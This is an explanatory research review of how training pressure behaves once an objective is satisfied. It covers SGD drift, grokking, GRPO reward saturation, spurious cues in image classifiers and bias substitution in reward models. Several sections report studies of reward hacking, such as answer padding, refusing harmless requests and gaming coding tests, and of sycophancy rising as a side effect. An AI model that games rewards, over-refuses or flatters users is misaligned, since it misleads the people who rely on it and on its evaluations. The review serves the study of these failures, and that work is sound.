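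Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explained how noise with no average direction can move the weights steadily in one direction. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a random sample of the data at each step.) The solutions with zero loss lie along the floor of a valley. Noise bounces the weights from side to side, and because the valley's shape changes along its length, the bounces don't quite cancel. They leave a small push along the floor, proportional to the square of the learning rate, η². Nothing opposes this push, so its effect accumulates. With label noise, it moves the weights toward parts of the valley where the loss rises less steeply on either side.

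The drift can be useful. Li and his co-authors studied a model with d possible inputs, of which only κ matter. When trained with label noise, the model can learn the right solution from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while plain gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. If 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, κ ln d is about 92 and d is 10,000, though the actual numbers of examples also depend on constant factors.

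A network can keep changing, sometimes for the better, after its average loss has gone as low as it can. The pressure behind this change exists before the objective is met. In the two-weight formula, the factor 1 − η²r² applies from the first step and has the most effect while errors are large. Reaching the curve only ends the larger movement that had hidden the drift, so the pressure is closer to being exposed than relocated.

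The drift also depends on noise in the training updates. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared three ways of training a nearly identical two-weight model. Gradient descent on all the data at once kept the difference between the squared weights constant. SGD on noisy data reduced it to zero. When they instead added random noise unrelated to the data, the difference grew without limit. If a model can fit every example exactly, random sampling adds no noise once it does, so the drift stops there too.

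Continued training can also lead to a sharper solution. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model with several outputs and found that SGD tends toward the solutions where its gradients fluctuate least. If the labels are equally noisy for every output, this is the flattest solution. If some outputs have noisier labels than others, it is a sharper one, and a large enough imbalance can make it arbitrarily sharp. Experiments with ordinary networks, including transformers, showed the same tendency. In one run, the sharpening stopped when the researchers switched partway through from SGD to gradient descent on all the data. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a different implicit bias for Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD.

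It is less clear how much this late drift helps in practice. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while randomly changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step. Test accuracy ended around 1.5% higher than without the changes. That comparison covers all of training, so it doesn't separate the benefit of drifting after a perfect fit from the benefit of noise earlier on.

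### Grokking

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, can also keep a network moving after it fits its data. The best-known case is grokking. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network soon got its training examples right but did badly on new ones. Much later, it suddenly began to get nearly all the new ones right.

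Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with a very small weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first move almost as if there were no decay, until they reach a solution. After a time proportional to 1/λ, they start to slide along the set of solutions toward smaller weights. The objective is the loss plus a penalty on the weights, so zero loss satisfies only part of it. In the two-weight example, the slide ends where u and v both equal √(1 − λ), slightly short of a perfect fit.

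*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an even simpler case. A model with three weights learns to add three numbers from one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit it perfectly. The model quickly finds weights that fit, then slowly moves to (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. But it moves there because those are the smallest weights that fit. If the true rule had been to triple the first number and ignore the others, the correct weights would have been (3, 0, 0), and the same process would have moved the model away from them. Boursier and his co-authors likewise note that their theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement on new data.

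Grokking doesn't always require weight decay. Boursier and colleagues cite classifiers that grokked without it, although the change tends to come later and less abruptly. They know of no such case among networks that predict a quantity. Classifiers probably differ because their usual loss never quite reaches zero. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, a classifier can always become a little more certain, so some of the original pressure remains.

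*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) attributes all the restructuring after memorization to the optimizer's built-in biases, and proves that several common optimizers share the shrinking property its theory requires. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar delay in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. On five kinds of grammatical contrast, the models first did well on examples close to text they had already seen, and only later on the rest. Because their overall training loss was still far from zero, this is evidence about delayed learning, not about what happens after an objective is satisfied.

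### Rewards that everyone earns

In reinforcement learning, a saturated reward can stop training on a question. GRPO gives each answer a score called its advantage, which is how many standard deviations the answer's reward is above or below its group's average. When the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

This kind of saturation sets in gradually. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will be all correct or all wrong. At a success rate of 90%, about 43% of groups are all correct, and at 99% about 92% are. Even then, the model may keep changing, because other questions in the batch can still affect it and many versions of GRPO include a penalty that pulls it back toward its starting point.

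Designers often don't want to spend computing time on groups of answers that teach the model nothing. DAPO, a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. In their tests on a US mathematics competition, adding this step raised the model's score from 42% to 50%. As the model masters the easier questions, harder ones fill a growing share of each batch. Success on some questions thus moves pressure to others, but this happens because people designed the procedure that way. If the original batches were kept, the reward gradient would fade instead.

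GRPO's formula can also shift pressure in a less deliberate way. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.01 for a confident tone. In a group of four with two right answers, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a confident tone adds only 0.02 to an answer's advantage. Once all four answers are right, their rewards differ only because of tone. If two are confident, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the same 0.01 adds 2 to the advantage. The pressure toward a confident tone has grown a hundredfold because the model learned to answer correctly.

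As in the ten-unit example, a small incentive controls the outcome once no larger one competes with it, but here the division also scales it up to the size of the incentive it replaced. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, leaves out the division, so the value of tone would stay at 0.01 throughout. A filter like DAPO's would drop the group because all its answers are correct. The calculation shows only what a single update favours, and how far a model's tone would change depends on how much the answers vary and what else is in the batch.

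### Targets written into the objective

Designers can also build a target into the objective, so that the pressure changes when training reaches it. In an early example for language models, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained a small dialogue model on two rewards, one for resembling a human reply and one for matching its intent. The quality of the replies improved as each reward rose, but only up to a point. The researchers located that point for each reward and used Lagrange multipliers to constrain the rewards to stay near it, which reduced the damage from pushing them too far.

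Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply a similar control to known forms of reward hacking. They estimate from a trained model's behaviour what reward it has learned to pursue, then separate the parts associated with tricks, such as padding an answer or refusing harmless requests. Further training maximizes the rest, while a penalty keeps the average trick reward H below a limit ε. The limit is typically 10–20% of H's original level. The weight of the penalty, λ, changes after each round:

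new λ = max(0, λ + α(H − ε))

Here α sets how fast the penalty adjusts. The penalty grows while H is above the limit and shrinks, possibly to zero, once H is below it. If the tricks still increase the rest of the reward, H tends to rise again and the penalty returns, until λ settles at a value that holds H at the limit.

In a test with a known true reward, this method reached a true reward of 4.35, compared with 3.52 for ordinary training on the flawed proxy. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 90.9%. The rate of correct refusals is a useful check on an off-target feature, because a model can easily refuse fewer harmless requests by refusing less of everything. A fixed penalty did about equally well, with a true reward of 4.38 and 8.2% of harmless requests refused. The adjustable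 penalty's advantage is that nobody has to choose its weight by hand.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each trick, so the penalty can't target a trick nobody has noticed. A large shift to unlisted tricks would probably have lowered the true reward in the first test, but a small one could have gone undetected.

Thresholded lexicographic learning specifies where the pressure should go once a goal's threshold is met. The designers rank their goals and set a threshold for each one except the last. The policy that scores higher on the first goal is preferred, but if two policies both score above the threshold, they count as tied and the second goal decides between them.

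In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) demonstrated their algorithm on two mathematical functions. It ignored the second function until the first reached its threshold of −0.5, then improved the second while keeping the first above that level. The two functions conflict, and the first is only −3.75 where the second is highest, so the algorithm adjusts each step to avoid undoing progress on goals already met.

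An older version, based on Q-learning, often fails. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a maze where the agent's first goal is to reach the exit and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Only the exit earns a reward for the first goal. Suppose that reward is 1, the threshold is also 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Stepping through the exit is then worth 1, but the move before it is worth 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The first goal therefore counts as unmet until the last move, so the agent ignores the bad tiles. Without the discount, every move is worth 1 as long as the agent could still reach the exit later. The first goal then counts as met everywhere, and the agent has no reason to leave the maze.

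Their own method can solve such mazes, but not reliably. When avoiding bad tiles was the first goal, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the exit came first. So even when people specify exactly what to optimize after a target is met, the algorithm may incorrectly estimate whether the target has been met or fail to learn the combined task.

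### Language models told to hold a level

A designer can also tell a language model what to aim for. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-based simulations. Each model ran each simulation 10 times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current state, its separate rewards and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two numbers.

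| Simulation | What the model should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini often took too little, in repeating cycles; Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| One quantity with a target | Keep it near the target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two quantities with targets | Keep both near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one quantity far above its target |
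| Two totals with diminishing returns | Share 10 units per step between them | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

The failures often followed a long period of sensible play. In one trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second quantity at nearly every step, although it was already high enough, and finished 227 units above the target. In another trial the additions grew from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and the second quantity ended almost 11,000 units too high. Throughout, the model kept topping up the first quantity when it ran low.

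Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble those of a runaway optimizer, and that the models may fall back on unbounded maximization when they are uncertain. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models increasingly copy their own past actions, and several details favour this second explanation.

The runaway behaviour greatly reduced the models' rewards. They earned one point per unit consumed, but once a quantity was more than 10 units over its target, they lost ten points for every unit of overshoot. In the last step of the first trial above, GPT-4o mini gained 9 points from consumption and lost 2,270. If it was maximizing anything, it was consumption rather than reward.

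The numbers also follow simple sequences. In a trial with two totals, GPT-4o mini split its 10 units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and repeated 0–10 to the end, despite instructions that balance was beneficial. In the resource simulation, the model cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stood at its maximum of 20. A maximizer would have harvested more, since under the simulation's growth formula it could have taken 5 every time and the stock would still have returned to 20. Copying explains this cycle, but an urge to consume more doesn't.

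But imitation alone doesn't explain why both models handled a single quantity well despite an equally long history, or why the first unnecessary addition occurred. The reward for consumption may have contributed to that addition. A quantity can be up to 10 units above its target without penalty, so a model gains a few points by raising it to the top of that range. This is a small remaining incentive of the kind discussed above, but it ends at the top of the range and can't justify an overshoot of 227 units.

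Hiding the past actions and showing only the current state, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose say is enough to play well, could test the imitation hypothesis. Removing the reward for consumption would test the other possible cause. Either way, the connection to optimization pressure is indirect, because the models' weights stayed fixed during the games and only the text in front of them changed. Any drive to maximize would have to come from earlier training.

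Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but report no failure rates, so their examples show that such failures happen but not how often. Both models date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision adds no newer ones. Current models can work on far longer tasks, so the old results are a poor guide to how they would behave. The simulations are short and cheap enough to rerun on current models.

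## Image classifiers: removing one misleading cue

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of the effects of a correction, because researchers can assemble each picture from parts and choose how often each part matches the correct label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built pictures with two misleading cues, corrected for one and measured the effect of the other. The title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another.

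The study is out of date as a guide to current models. It appeared at a 2023 conference, and most of its experiments use ResNet-50, a network design from 2015. Its method is still worth examining closely because it runs the same training with and without the correction and measures a known off-target feature in both.

### The UrbanCars experiment

In the UrbanCars dataset, a network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with an object, such as a stop sign or a cow, to its right. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Of the 8,000 training pictures, both match in about 7,220, only the object matches in 380, only the background matches in 380, and neither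 matches in 20. In the test pictures, each matches half the time.

Li and colleagues first calculate ordinary accuracy, weighting each kind of picture by how often it occurs in training. The background gap is how far accuracy falls below that level when only the background is wrong. The object gap is the fall when only the object is wrong, and the joint gap is the fall when both are wrong.

Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy, with a background gap of 15.3 points, an object gap of 11.2 and a joint gap of 69.2, much larger than the other two combined. When one cue misleads, the car and the other cue together can usually outweigh it, but the car alone rarely outweighs two misleading cues.

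Some correction methods need labels for the background or object in each picture. SUBG discards pictures until every labelled combination of car type and cue is equally common. Domain-independent training (DI) keeps all the pictures but trains a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue. With labels for the object only, SUBG eliminated the object gap but widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. With labels for the background only, DI widened the object gap from 11.3 to 27.0 points. The starting figures vary slightly because the labels also affect which training checkpoint the researchers keep. Two other methods also widened whichever gap had no labels.

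| Method | Labels used | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DI | Object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| SUBG | Background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| DI | Background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| SUBG | Both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
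| DI | Both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Mixup | None in training | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | None in training | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None in training | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

A negative gap means accuracy was higher than usual. With labels for both cues, DI's gaps nearly vanished, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 89.0%.

The joint gap shrank in all eight experiments that used labels for one cue. Correcting for the object cue made the networks worse on pictures where only the background misled them, but better on pictures where both cues misled them.

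Other methods reduced one gap without widening the other. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, reduced all three gaps a little. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes very confident outputs, barely changed the background gap but cut the object gap by two-thirds and the joint gap by nearly half.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, cut all three gaps sharply. It makes extra training pictures by swapping in backgrounds or objects from the other class. Three output layers share one network, with one trained on the original pictures, one on those with new backgrounds and one on those with new objects. Another small classifier predicts which kind of picture it is and weights the three outputs accordingly. The method doesn't need labels for the cues in each picture, but its designers have to know which cues to swap.

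Methods that guess which pictures contain a misleading cue had mixed results. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with far more repeats of the pictures the first one misclassified. On UrbanCars, networks learn to use the background first and the object slightly later. With one preliminary pass through the data, JTT cut the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. With two passes, it widened the background gap to 23.3 and cut the object gap to 5.3.

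### How much the rebalancing explains

SUBG discards data as well as removing a cue. Only about 200 pictures of each type of car have the wrong object, so balancing the data by object leaves about 800 of the 8,000 pictures. A network trained on a tenth as many pictures probably recognizes cars less well, and it might rely more on the background even with the object cue intact. Li and colleagues compared SUBG with training on all 8,000 pictures, so the 60-point gap combines the effects of removing a cue and losing data. A fairer comparison would be with training on 800 pictures chosen at random, with both cues intact.

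SUBG discards even more data when it balances both cues. Only about 10 pictures of each type of car have both the wrong background and the wrong object, which leaves 80 training pictures in total. This probably explains most of the fall in ordinary accuracy to 71.1%.

But rebalancing can't explain all of the widening. DI discards nothing, and it still widened the background gap to 36.1 points. Group DRO, which keeps all the pictures but gives more weight to groups with high error, widened it to 31.4. A fourth method, DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data, widened it to only 19.1.

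Changing the pictures themselves can also accidentally strengthen another cue. Li and colleagues found one such cue in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate such watermarks with cartons. The researchers added a similar watermark to every test photograph to create a test set called ImageNet-W. A standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

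Li and colleagues then tried methods meant to reduce reliance on watermarks, texture or background. Style transfer, which redraws photographs with a different texture, reduced the loss of accuracy on unusual textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But the loss from watermarks rose from 25.4 to 25.9 points, and the watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points. They point out that style transfer preserves the watermark's shape and sometimes makes it stand out more, which would make the watermark a better cue in the altered pictures.

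The ImageNet results are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. Many of the ImageNet increases are small. ImageNet has 50 test photographs of cartons, so a rise of six points is three photographs. Li and colleagues emphasize that every existing method in their main comparison worsened at least one of five measures. But if a method had no real effect and each measure were equally likely to go up or down, at least one would get worse about 97% of the time.

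Last Layer Ensemble improved all five measures. A single output layer trained on the same altered photographs also improved all five, though mostly by less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from addressing all the known cues together.

### Why the other gap widens

The usual explanation is that both cues reduce the same loss, so when one is removed, the network has to rely more on the other. Suppose the background and the object each add 3 to a network's log-odds for the right answer. The network gives the right answer a probability of about 99.8% with both cues and 95.3% with only the background. The gradient on each cue is proportional to the remaining error, so removing the object makes the push toward relying on the background about 19 times as strong, which would count as relocation.

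However, a stronger push towards a cue during training need not make the final model rely on it more. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed a linear model in which the cues are independent once the right answer is fixed, as in UrbanCars. In ordinary logistic regression, the best weight for each cue then depends only on how reliable that cue is, so removing the object does not change the background's final weight. A cue that is right 95% of the time contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to the score.

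The background gap can still widen. Suppose the car adds 2 to the score, and each cue adds 3 if it helps and subtracts 3 if it misleads. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

| Misleading cues | Total with both cues in use | Total after removing the object cue |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Background and object | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

When only the background misleads, the network used to be right because the car and the object together outweighed the background. With the object cue removed, the network is wrong, even though it gives the background no more weight than before. This is exposure, because the weakness was already there. Alavi proved that in this model, accuracy on the worst group of pictures never falls as designers remove more cues, though other groups can get worse. If the car contributes more than all the remaining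 cues combined, the designers don't need to remove those cues.

Li and colleagues' results fit this account in one respect. If a network ignores the object, a misleading object shouldn't affect its accuracy, so the background gap should equal the joint gap. With object labels, the background and joint gaps were 60.2 and 62.4 points for SUBG, and 36.1 and 35.8 for DI. Before the correction, the network classified only about 29% of pictures correctly when both cues were misleading. The correction lowered its accuracy with a misleading background alone toward its accuracy with two misleading cues. But the match doesn't rule out relocation, because relying more on the background would widen both gaps equally.

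Pressure is more likely to move from one cue to another when the cues duplicate each other. If the background and the object always agreed, the linear model could split a total contribution of 2.9 between them, and if one were removed, the other would have to contribute all of it. The same applies to any score that combines several cues, including the learned rewards used to train language models.

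### Later tests with several cues

Alavi tested the lost-support explanation with pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the animal 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with every combination of cues randomized, using five random seeds for each. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when a newly randomized cue had been helping and another cue still misled. The cue's effect on each picture, measured before its removal, predicted the size of the changes with a correlation of 0.85. Much of the damage was therefore predictable without assuming that the other cues had gained influence.

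One prediction was that accuracy would stay the same on pictures whose misleading cues were all among those already randomized, but it fell by 8.5 points. The networks recognized the animals themselves only about 73% of the time, and helpful cues had let them classify some of the other pictures correctly.

Randomizing four of eight cues reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and rose in none, so randomizing some cues did not protect against the others.

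Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and measured reliance more directly, by swapping the object in a finished picture and checking whether the network's prediction changed. JTT again widened the object gap, from 10.1 to 16.4 points, though the result varied considerably across three runs. But the share of predictions that changed with the object fell from 18.0% to 13.7%. If the object had kept its old influence, that share should have risen, because the background would no longer help counteract it. By this measure, the network relied less on the object even though the object gap grew.

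Some evidence does suggest that a network relies less on one cue when another is available. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with both background and watermark cues performed better than those trained with only the background cue, and worse than those trained with only the watermark. The paper concludes that adding the watermark reduced reliance on the background. This is the reverse of removing a cue, but the paper infers reliance from accuracy, which can mislead, as the voting example shows.

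The later tests also suggest that correcting both cues need not reduce accuracy as much as DI did. Alavi replaced the background and object at random in every UrbanCars training picture while keeping the car. The background gap fell to 0.5 points and the object gap to 2.1, the joint gap disappeared, and ordinary accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. Exact swaps require pictures that can be separated cleanly into layers. When an AI image editor made the changes instead, accuracy on the worst group reached 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact swaps and 20.0% for ordinary training.

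The side effects are smaller when a network recognizes the real subject well. Alavi fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on photographs of birds with a background cue and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Removing both cues raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

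Large pretrained models still have trouble with UrbanCars. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and reported results separately for groups with a wrong background, a wrong object or both. CLIP's lowest accuracies in these groups were 4.0%, 13.7% and 0%. A correction called FairerCLIP raised all three, to 64.5%, 69.4% and 58.1%. Many comparisons don't allow each cue to be checked separately. *BiasEdit* (2026), for example, compares methods for recognizing smiles in photographs where smiling is correlated with both gender and age, but reports only ordinary and worst-group accuracy. A method could reduce reliance on gender while increasing reliance on age, and those two figures might not show it.

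## Reward models: correcting one bias

A reward model, like an image classifier, combines several cues into one score, so removing one cue could have similar side effects. But developers use the corrected score to train another model, and the side effects appear in that model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction aimed at one bias changes another and does not improve quality.

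### How a reward model acquires its biases

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that a person or an AI judge preferred. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature more common among preferred answers can therefore raise an answer's score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

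Length is the best-documented example. In two large collections of human comparisons cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a rule favouring the longer answer agrees with about 57% of the choices. A reward model based on length alone could match this rate by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. The difference is small, but a language model trained on the score can keep increasing its reward by writing more. The preference for length is partly reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more information.

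Confidence earns higher scores for a similar reason. Human raters tend to mark down expressions of doubt, and they miss more factual errors in assertive text. Reward models trained on such ratings can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Appending a higher confidence figure to an answer can be enough to raise its score. Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, also scores higher because agreement with a user's stated beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

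These features are not independent. Language models can write more when they are unsure, adding hedges and qualifications, so longer answers may also be less confident. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and flattery in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the analysis covered only posters whom other users had judged at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. But siding with the poster in a separate one-word verdict had no reliable association with the length of the full answer.

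### What a correction changes

A simple way to correct for length is to estimate how much the score rises with length in a fixed collection of answers, then subtract that amount. If each extra 100 tokens (words or parts of words) adds 0.5 to the score, a 300-token answer loses 1.5. Repeating the estimate on the same collection will then always give a weight of zero on length and the same weights as before on the other listed features, because the correction subtracts exactly the estimated effect of length.

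The language model trained on the corrected score will produce different answers from those in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues call the collection the audit distribution and the trained model's answers the policy-induced distribution. Their central argument is that researchers usually test corrections on the audit distribution, but the effects that matter occur on the policy-induced one.

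The correction also depends on which collection of answers is used to estimate it. In one of their calculated examples, the score contains the term x + x², where x is length measured from the average, and this term falls and then rises as answers get longer. A collection centred on average length gives an estimated weight on length of 1. A collection of mostly short answers gives about −1.4, and subtracting this negative weight adds a reward for length. With the same reward model, starting model and strength of training, the first correction lowers true quality and the second raises it.

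### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value.

The researchers then tested the twelve trained models and the original on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On TriviaQA, each model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. To measure flattery, they counted how often each model abandoned a correct answer after a user questioned it.

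| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

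The runs with no penalty rule out two other explanations for the damage. Ordinary training did not cause it, because confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels in those runs. The penalty also did not merely expose an old weakness, because the models trained without it scored better on the same tests.

The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the largest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

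Flattery didn't change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original model gave way so often that the rate had little room to rise, but at 58% it could still have risen a good deal. By these measures, the penalty affected confidence and factual accuracy but not flattery or multiple-choice performance.

It is less clear that the penalty released pressure by removing a bias. Training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers cut off training answers at 256 tokens. With the largest penalty, training shortened answers by 22 tokens. The penalty may therefore have created a new pressure toward shorter answers as well as cancelling the old pressure toward longer ones.

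Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure how much the reward model's score depended on confidence in these runs. They propose comparing answers to the same prompt, with length held constant, to see whether the more confident ones score higher. It would also be useful to train on the length penalty without the reward model. If confidence rose just as much, brevity would be enough to explain the increase.

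### Why confidence can rise when length loses its reward

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If b is the strength of that penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(score / b)

Suppose answers differ in one feature x, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is gx. The bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the new distribution is proportional to

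e^(−x²/2 + gx/b) = e^(−(x − g/b)²/2) × a constant

This is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to g/b. The same algebra with several features gives

shift in the averages = Sg / b

where g lists the weights in the score and S is the matrix of variances and covariances in the starting model's answers. For length and confidence, each with variance 1 and with covariance ρ between them, this becomes

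length shift = (g₁ + ρg₂) / b

confidence shift = (ρg₁ + g₂) / b

Let the weight on length be 1, the weight on confidence be 0.6, and b be 1. The correction sets the weight on length to zero.

| Covariance ρ | Length shift before | Length shift after | Confidence shift before | Confidence shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

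When length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5, long answers tend to be less confident. The reward for length therefore held confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise from 0.1 to 0.6, which counts as relocation. With no covariance, removing the reward doesn't change confidence. With a positive covariance, the reward had been raising both features, so both fall when it is removed.

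The weight on confidence is 0.6 throughout. Nothing transfers from one weight to the other, and they don't share a budget like the one that moves effort in the resource model. If the designers removed both weights, neither average would shift, so the calculation doesn't support the idea that the total pressure stays the same.

The rise in confidence equals −ρg₁/b, which doesn't contain g₂. It would be just as large if the reward model gave no weight to confidence, although the shift would then go from −0.5 to 0 instead of from 0.1 to 0.6. A rise in confidence after a length correction therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has begun to exploit a second flaw in the reward.

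Full removal also overshoots in the top row. Answers become shorter than the starting model's, even though nothing penalizes length, because the reward for confidence favours short answers. Removing only 70% of the weight on length would bring the length shift to zero, with a confidence shift of 0.45. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several partial corrections when a full one fails to improve quality.

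Rescaling can move pressure onto confidence even when length and confidence don't covary. In the middle row, removing the length term reduces the standard deviation of the score from about 1.17 to 0.6. Many training methods, including GRPO, divide rewards by their spread. If the corrected score is rescaled to its old spread, the weight on confidence rises from 0.6 to about 1.17, and the confidence shift rises with it. A test that only ranks answers can't detect this, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

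Real answers don't follow bell curves, and training rarely reaches the best possible policy, so the formula can at most predict the direction of a change. Even the direction is hard to predict for some pairs of biases. Length and flattery seem to be negatively associated in the Reddit answers, which would make flattery rise under a length penalty. Flattery did not clearly rise in the experiment, but the experiment measured a different kind of flattery in a different model.

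Other evidence suggests that some biases rise and fall together. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a language model trained to exploit either length or flattery came to exploit the other more too. If the reverse also holds, correcting one could reduce both. They also trained a model only to game coding tests, and it became 22.5% more sycophantic even though sycophancy wasn't rewarded. The increase sped up once the coding exploit had saturated, as one would expect if pressure were moving elsewhere. But the model had also had more training by then, so the timing alone doesn't show that saturation was the cause.

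### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured how true quality changes as training against an uncorrected reward model moves a language model further from its starting point. Quality improved up to a certain distance and then declined.

That work keeps the reward fixed while the amount of optimization grows, whereas bias substitution can happen when only the reward changes. In the Gaussian calculation, halving b doubles every shift, so if true quality depends linearly on the features, it keeps rising or keeps falling as b shrinks and never peaks. A peak requires something the calculation leaves out, such as a reward that stops tracking quality among unusual answers. Even without a peak, removing the weight on length raises confidence at every value of b when the covariance is negative, so stopping training early can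 limit the side effect but not prevent it.
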